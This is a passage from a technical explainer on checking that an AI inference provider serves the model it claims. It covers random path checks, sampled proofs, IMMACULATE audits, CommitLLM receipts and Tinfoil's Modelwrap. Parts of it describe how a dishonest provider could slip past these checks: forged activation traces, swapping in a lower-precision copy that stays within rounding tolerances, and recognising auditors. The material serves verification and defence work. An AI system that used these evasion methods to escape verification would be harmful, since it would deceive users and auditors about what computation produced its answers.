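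For Llama-2-7B, the committed model was the chat version and the substitute was the base version Meta had made it from. Their weights differ by only about 5% on average. Across 25 pieces of text, the average difference in activations rose from about 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last.

These results are encouraging for catching a provider that swaps in a related model of the same size, but they come from only 25 texts and one pair of language models. The experiments didn't include lower-precision copies, which are among the most likely substitutes and the hardest to detect. The researchers leave those for future work and note that a dishonest provider might exploit rounding errors.

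The measurement also differs from the verifier's check because it compares the substitute's activations with those of an honest run, which the verifier doesn't have. The verifier can only test whether the activations it receives agree with one another under the committed weights. Two traces can be far apart while many of these local checks pass, so a minimum of 0.070 doesn't directly measure how often a path check would catch the substitute. The paper describes a way to estimate the failure rate by running the path check itself, and results from that procedure would be more convincing.

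The researchers also tried to forge traces. In about 3.5 million path evaluations on Llama-2-7B, their reconstructed activations never came closer than 0.373 to the real ones. A second attack, which altered the model's own answer instead of using a substitute, came as close as 0.031. They consider both attacks failures but acknowledge that stronger ones may exist.

The soundness of checking a random path is limited by the width of the model's layers. If a provider changes a single activation in a layer of N neurons, a random path goes through that neuron with probability 1/N. In the example above, N was 2, so the verifier had an even chance of catching the false answer. Llama-2-7B has layers at least 4,096 neurons wide, so one path would have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching such a change.

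The verifier can ask for more paths. With k independent paths, the chance of catching the change is

```
1 − (1 − 1/N)^k
```

For N = 4,096, a 95% chance requires about 12,270 paths. At 3.4 MB each, the openings would total about 42 GB if none overlapped. The whole model is about 14 GB at 2 bytes per weight, so it would be easier to send the verifier the weights.

How much this limit matters depends on the provider's motive. A provider that wants to save money runs a smaller or cheaper model for the whole answer, so its trace differs in many places. Anchuri and colleagues point out that penalties can make up for a low detection rate. If a provider saves a tenth of a cent per false answer and every answer faces a check that catches 1 in 4,096, a fine of more than about $4.10 per caught answer removes the profit. A provider that wants to change a few important decisions may not care about the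 fine. The researchers say their analysis extends to full soundness for classifiers with only two possible answers, because the only false answer is the opposite one. They leave the problem open for language models.

*Seal, Then Sample* also samples the computation, but replaces the opened numbers with cryptographic proofs. The provider divides the computation into chunks and commits to the activations at every boundary before it learns which chunks the verifier wants. It then proves those chunks, plus the ones that contain the question and the answer. For Llama-2-70B, the prototype committed to 163 chunks and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. The verifier needed 46.3 seconds and no copy of the weights. A proof checks a chunk much more thoroughly than a path does because it covers the whole chunk. But if one of the 163 chunks is false and the verifier chooses at random, the five proofs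 will include it at most about 3% of the time.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a *refereed* protocol for a user who can send the same question to two providers, at least one of which is honest. Both providers commit to their traces. If their answers differ, a referee compares the traces at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half where they first diverge, and so on until it reaches the first activation on which they disagree. The referee has to recompute only that neuron, using the committed weights. A trace of 50 million activations takes about 26 rounds. Both providers must do the arithmetic in exactly the same way, since otherwise two honest providers could disagree.

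### Proving a small sample of requests

Guo and colleagues also base IMMACULATE on the provider's motive. A provider that uses a cheaper model to save money has to do it often for the saving to be worth the risk, so an auditor can pose as an ordinary customer and demand proof for a few thousand answers instead of all of them.

The provider first publishes a hash of a *full-precision reference*, a version of the model that calculates with less rounding than the one it serves. It then uses its normal 16-bit version to answer requests. At each step of an answer, the model produces a list of scores, called *logits*, that determine how likely each possible next token is. The provider records the logits and sends a hash of them with the answer. The auditor identifies itself and asks for a proof only after it has received the answer and this hash.

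Rounding makes the two versions' logits differ slightly, so the provider proves how far apart they were at each step. If rounding leads the versions to choose different tokens even once, the rest of their answers may have little in common, so the reference follows the tokens that the served model chose. The proof then compares the two sets of probabilities, for example by adding up the absolute differences and dividing by two. Probabilities of 60% and 40% are 0.1 away from 50% and 50%. The collected distances form the *logit distance distribution*.

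The table gives the results for a provider that claims to serve a 16-bit LLaMA3-70B.

| Model that answered | Steps with a distance above 0.1 | Steps with a distance above 0.3 | Requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B at 16 bits (honest) | 0.017% | 0.00019% | none |
| 70B at 8 bits | 1.7% | 0.054% | 5.3% to 9.7% |
| 8B | 11% | 6.2% | 42% to 99% |

The auditor flags a request if the share of steps above a chosen distance is too high. The ranges in the last column cover three sets of questions. Across the four models tested, the auditor flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of the 8-bit answers. In most settings, at least nine out of ten such answers would therefore probably pass an individual check, so the test is useful only over many requests.

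Let α be the share of requests on which the provider cheats, p the chance of flagging a false answer, and η the acceptable chance of missing the fraud altogether. The auditor needs

```
N  =  log η / log(1 − α·p)
```

requests. With α = 10%, p = 1% and η = 5%, N is about 3,000. If the provider cheats on only 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000.

This calculation assumes that one flagged request is enough to fail the provider. Guo and colleagues propose a more cautious rule that tolerates three flags a day, so that an honest provider almost never fails. With 3,000 requests a day and the same values of α and p, the auditor would expect three flags a day and would see four or more on about 35% of days. The provider would probably pass on any given day, but its chance of passing every day for a month would be about 2 in a million.

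The false-alarm rate is less certain. The researchers tested only a few thousand requests and saw no false alarms. They estimated the rate at below 1 in 100,000 per request by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest results and extrapolating from it. The estimate could be wrong if some unusual kind of request produces larger rounding errors than anything in the tests.

Recording the logits reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 0.3% to 1.0%. Proofs take 400 to 900 times as long as the original answers, so a day's 3,000 proofs would take as long as 1.2 to 2.7 million ordinary answers. That is a small addition for a service with billions of requests a day, as the paper says. But the number of audits doesn't fall with the size of the service, so a reseller with 100,000 requests a day would spend far more time on proofs than on answers. Small resellers also have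 the worst record of substitution.

The scheme depends on both hashes being binding. If the hash of the reference weren't binding, the provider could give one model to an auditor for testing and use another as the reference in later proofs. The distances would then look small because the proof would compare the substitute with itself. The hash of the logits stops the provider from making up better logits after learning that a request came from an auditor.

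The system also works only if the provider can't recognise the auditor beforehand. The design is meant to avoid special GPUs, but the prototype recomputes the answer inside an Intel enclave on an ordinary processor instead of using a purely cryptographic proof, so anyone who relies on its results has to trust that hardware.

The assumption about motive also excludes some of the most worrying cases. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, and they leave out attacks that cost more than honest service. These assumptions are reasonable for a company trying to save on hardware. But a provider that shows its auditor a fair model and its users a biased one may be willing to pay extra, and may need to change only a few answers.

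### Receipts that the provider opens on request

The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass presented CommitLLM, a system for models with public weights, in April 2026. The provider returns a short receipt with each answer and keeps the data needed to check it for a limited time. During that time, the verifier can pick some tokens and ask the provider to open the computation behind them. A copy of the project's repository page, LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, gives the details.

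The receipt commits the provider to the trace, the prompt, the settings and the random numbers used to choose tokens. It therefore covers several changes that a digest of the weights would miss, such as a different sampling temperature.

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. CommitLLM checks these products with a method named after the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose the provider claims that a table W times a list x gives y. The verifier has chosen a secret random list r in advance and calculated v = r·W. It now only has to check that

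```
v · x  =  r · y
```

For example, suppose W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and x is (4, 5). The correct product is (13, 15). If r is (7, 2), then v is (14, 13), and both sides of the equation are 121. If the provider claims (13, 16), the right side is 123 and the check fails. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 16.8 million multiplications, while the check takes 8,192.

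A false product passes only if it happens to satisfy the same equation, which is very unlikely when the verifier draws r from a large range. A provider that knew r could easily construct a false product that passes, so the verifier has to keep r secret. Passing the check therefore convinces only the verifier and people who trust that verifier. Anyone else has to build their own key from the public weights.

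The verifier calculates v from its own copy of the weights, so a provider that ran a different model with the same digest would still fail the check on these tables. Binding matters earlier, when the verifier confirms that it downloaded the model the auditor tested. It also matters for the receipt, because the provider must not be able to change the trace after learning which tokens the verifier picked. The Merkle proof for the table of token embeddings (the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model) depends on binding too.

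The published overheads are moderate. Recording the trace adds 12% to 14% during generation, according to the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, and a routine check of Llama 70B takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor. LambdaClass puts a full check of one token at about 10 milliseconds. The 12% to 14% excludes the larger job of building the commitments, which the prototype doesn't yet do in the background. The provider must also store the retained data until the audit period ends.

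A routine check covers ten of the 80 layers in Llama 70B. Each new token also depends on stored results from earlier tokens, and the check only samples these, so it can miss a false value. A deep audit opens everything the verifier asks for, but requires more data. The software is still under development, and the latest version of its method for checking attention (the part of the model that combines information from different tokens) has been measured only on models with 7 and 8 billion weights.

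### Checking weights as they load

With Modelwrap, Tinfoil doesn't check the computation at all. It checks the weights before the computation starts, then trusts an enclave to use them properly. The Merkle root reaches the enclave's attestation through a chain of hashes, which ends in the measurement that the hardware signs at start-up:

```
weights → Merkle root → configuration file → SHA-256 → kernel command line → signed measurement
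```

Tinfoil's technical documentation describes the last steps. The kernel command line, a short text that the operating system receives when it starts, contains the hash of the configuration file. The configuration file contains the Merkle root. A collision at any of these steps could let the provider load different weights without changing the signed measurement.

A Linux component called dm-verity checks each 4 KB block of weights against the root whenever the inference software reads it from disk. If the block doesn't match, the read fails and the software never receives the data. Android phones have used dm-verity since 2013 to protect their system files.

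Checking every read is safer than checking the whole file once, because the machine's operator controls the disk and could change the file after the check but before the software loads it. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for not relying on a signed model file alone.

According to Tinfoil's code documentation, *Modelwrap* (2026), the enclave always uses SHA-256 and 4,096-byte blocks, and it takes the amount of data from the signed configuration. It ignores the disk header that would otherwise supply these values, because nobody has verified that header. This prevents a provider from changing how the enclave interprets the tree without changing the root.

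Modelwrap also mixes a *salt*, a fixed extra string, into the hashes. It derives the salt from the model's name and revision, so the provider knows it in advance and could account for it when preparing two colliding models. Because of the salt, the same files have a different root under a different name, which matters when people compare roots.

The hash tree takes up little storage, so the main drawback is slower loading. The company reports that loading a model from a fast disk takes about 80% longer when none of it is already in memory. This delay normally happens once, when the server starts. After the weights are in GPU memory, dm-verity does no further checks, so answers take no longer than usual.

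From then on, the user relies on the AMD or Intel processor to keep the operator out of the enclave and to sign only true measurements. The enclave checks each NVIDIA GPU's own attestation and refuses to start if it fails. Tinfoil's users also rely on GitHub, which builds the software, and on the Sigstore log, which records the measurements that the software should produce. Trusting all of these is reasonable for many purposes. But while a provider that gets past one random path check has passed only that check, a flaw in the processor could undermine every answer at once.

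The digest behind a model's name can also change. Users of Tinfoil's service connect to a router, which runs in its own enclave and forwards each question to the enclave with the right model. The router's code fixes which code repository belongs to each model name, but it accepts the latest release from that repository, and a new release could contain a different Merkle root. A user who verifies just the router learns only that the answer came from an approved release under that name. To apply an audit result, the user has to look up which release was in use and compare its root with the one in the audit report. The user can do this because the router publishes the release it has verified for each model, and every reply names the enclave that produced it.

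### Exact digests and approximate checks

A digest check requires an exact match, but checks on a model's calculations rarely do, because two computers can run the same weights correctly and still get slightly different results.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. In the bfloat16 format, whole numbers between 256 and 512 are stored in steps of two, so 257 rounds to 256. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. GPUs usually add at higher precision, which makes such differences smaller, but they split long sums among many processors and don't always combine the parts in the same order.

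A verifier has to accept small differences, because requiring exact agreement would reject honest providers. It will therefore also accept a slightly different model if the effect on the activations or logits is small enough. The provider can make this substitution without finding a collision, and the commitment is still binding, because the two models have different digests and only one matches the published digest.

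| System | Exact check | Check with a tolerance | What a pass covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path check | openings of weights and activations | recomputed activations | one answer, along one path |
| IMMACULATE | hashes of the reference and the logits | distance between logits | the provider's traffic during the audit |
| CommitLLM | matrix products and most other steps | attention | the tokens and layers that the provider opened |
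| Modelwrap | every block read from disk | none | answers from that enclave while its hardware is secure |

The size of the tolerance can decide whether a check works. Anchuri and colleagues suggest accepting differences of up to about 0.0001. In one of their experiments on a very small network, no forged trace passed in every layer at a tolerance of 0.0001 or 0.001, but about 12% did at 0.01 and about 73% did at 0.1.

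A tolerance of 0.0001 may be too strict for a real service. Float16 values between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding alone can change an activation by almost 0.0005. With bfloat16, rounding can change it by almost 0.004. The smallest average difference between the two Llama models was 0.013, only about three times the bfloat16 rounding error. The verifier could still tell these two models apart in later layers, where they differed more, but a closer substitute might differ by less than the tolerance an honest provider needs.

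CommitLLM limits the problem by serving models with 8-bit whole numbers, which computers can multiply and add without rounding. Only attention still needs a tolerance. In tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context, LambdaClass found that more than 99.8% of the values were within one step of the recomputed result on the 8-bit scale. The largest differences were eight steps for one model and nine for the other. Because the provider serves the 8-bit model, it has to commit to that version rather than the 16-bit original.

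Modelwrap has no tolerance because it compares files, not results. Two enclaves with the same weights may still round differently, so their answers are not necessarily reproducible. The user accepts whatever the approved software computes.

A small tolerance is harmless for most answers, but it can matter when a decision is close. Suppose a model gives "approve" a probability of 50.1% and "refuse" 49.9%, while a slightly altered copy gives the opposite figures. The two are 0.002 apart by the measure in IMMACULATE, far below the 0.1 used in the table of results. If the server always picks the more likely word, one model approves the application and the other refuses it. The applicant can't use a check that allows for rounding to find out which answer the committed weights should have given.

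Full proofs of inference avoid this by using whole numbers throughout. But Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that when the weights are private, a valid proof doesn't show how much computation the provider used to produce the answer.

An auditor who expects users to rely on an approximate check should publish the digest with the check's tolerance and the number format and software it assumes. Repeating the audit on a few versions the check would accept, such as an 8-bit copy that usually passes, would also help. If the audit results differ in ways that matter to users, the tolerance is too wide for that audit, however strong the hash function is.
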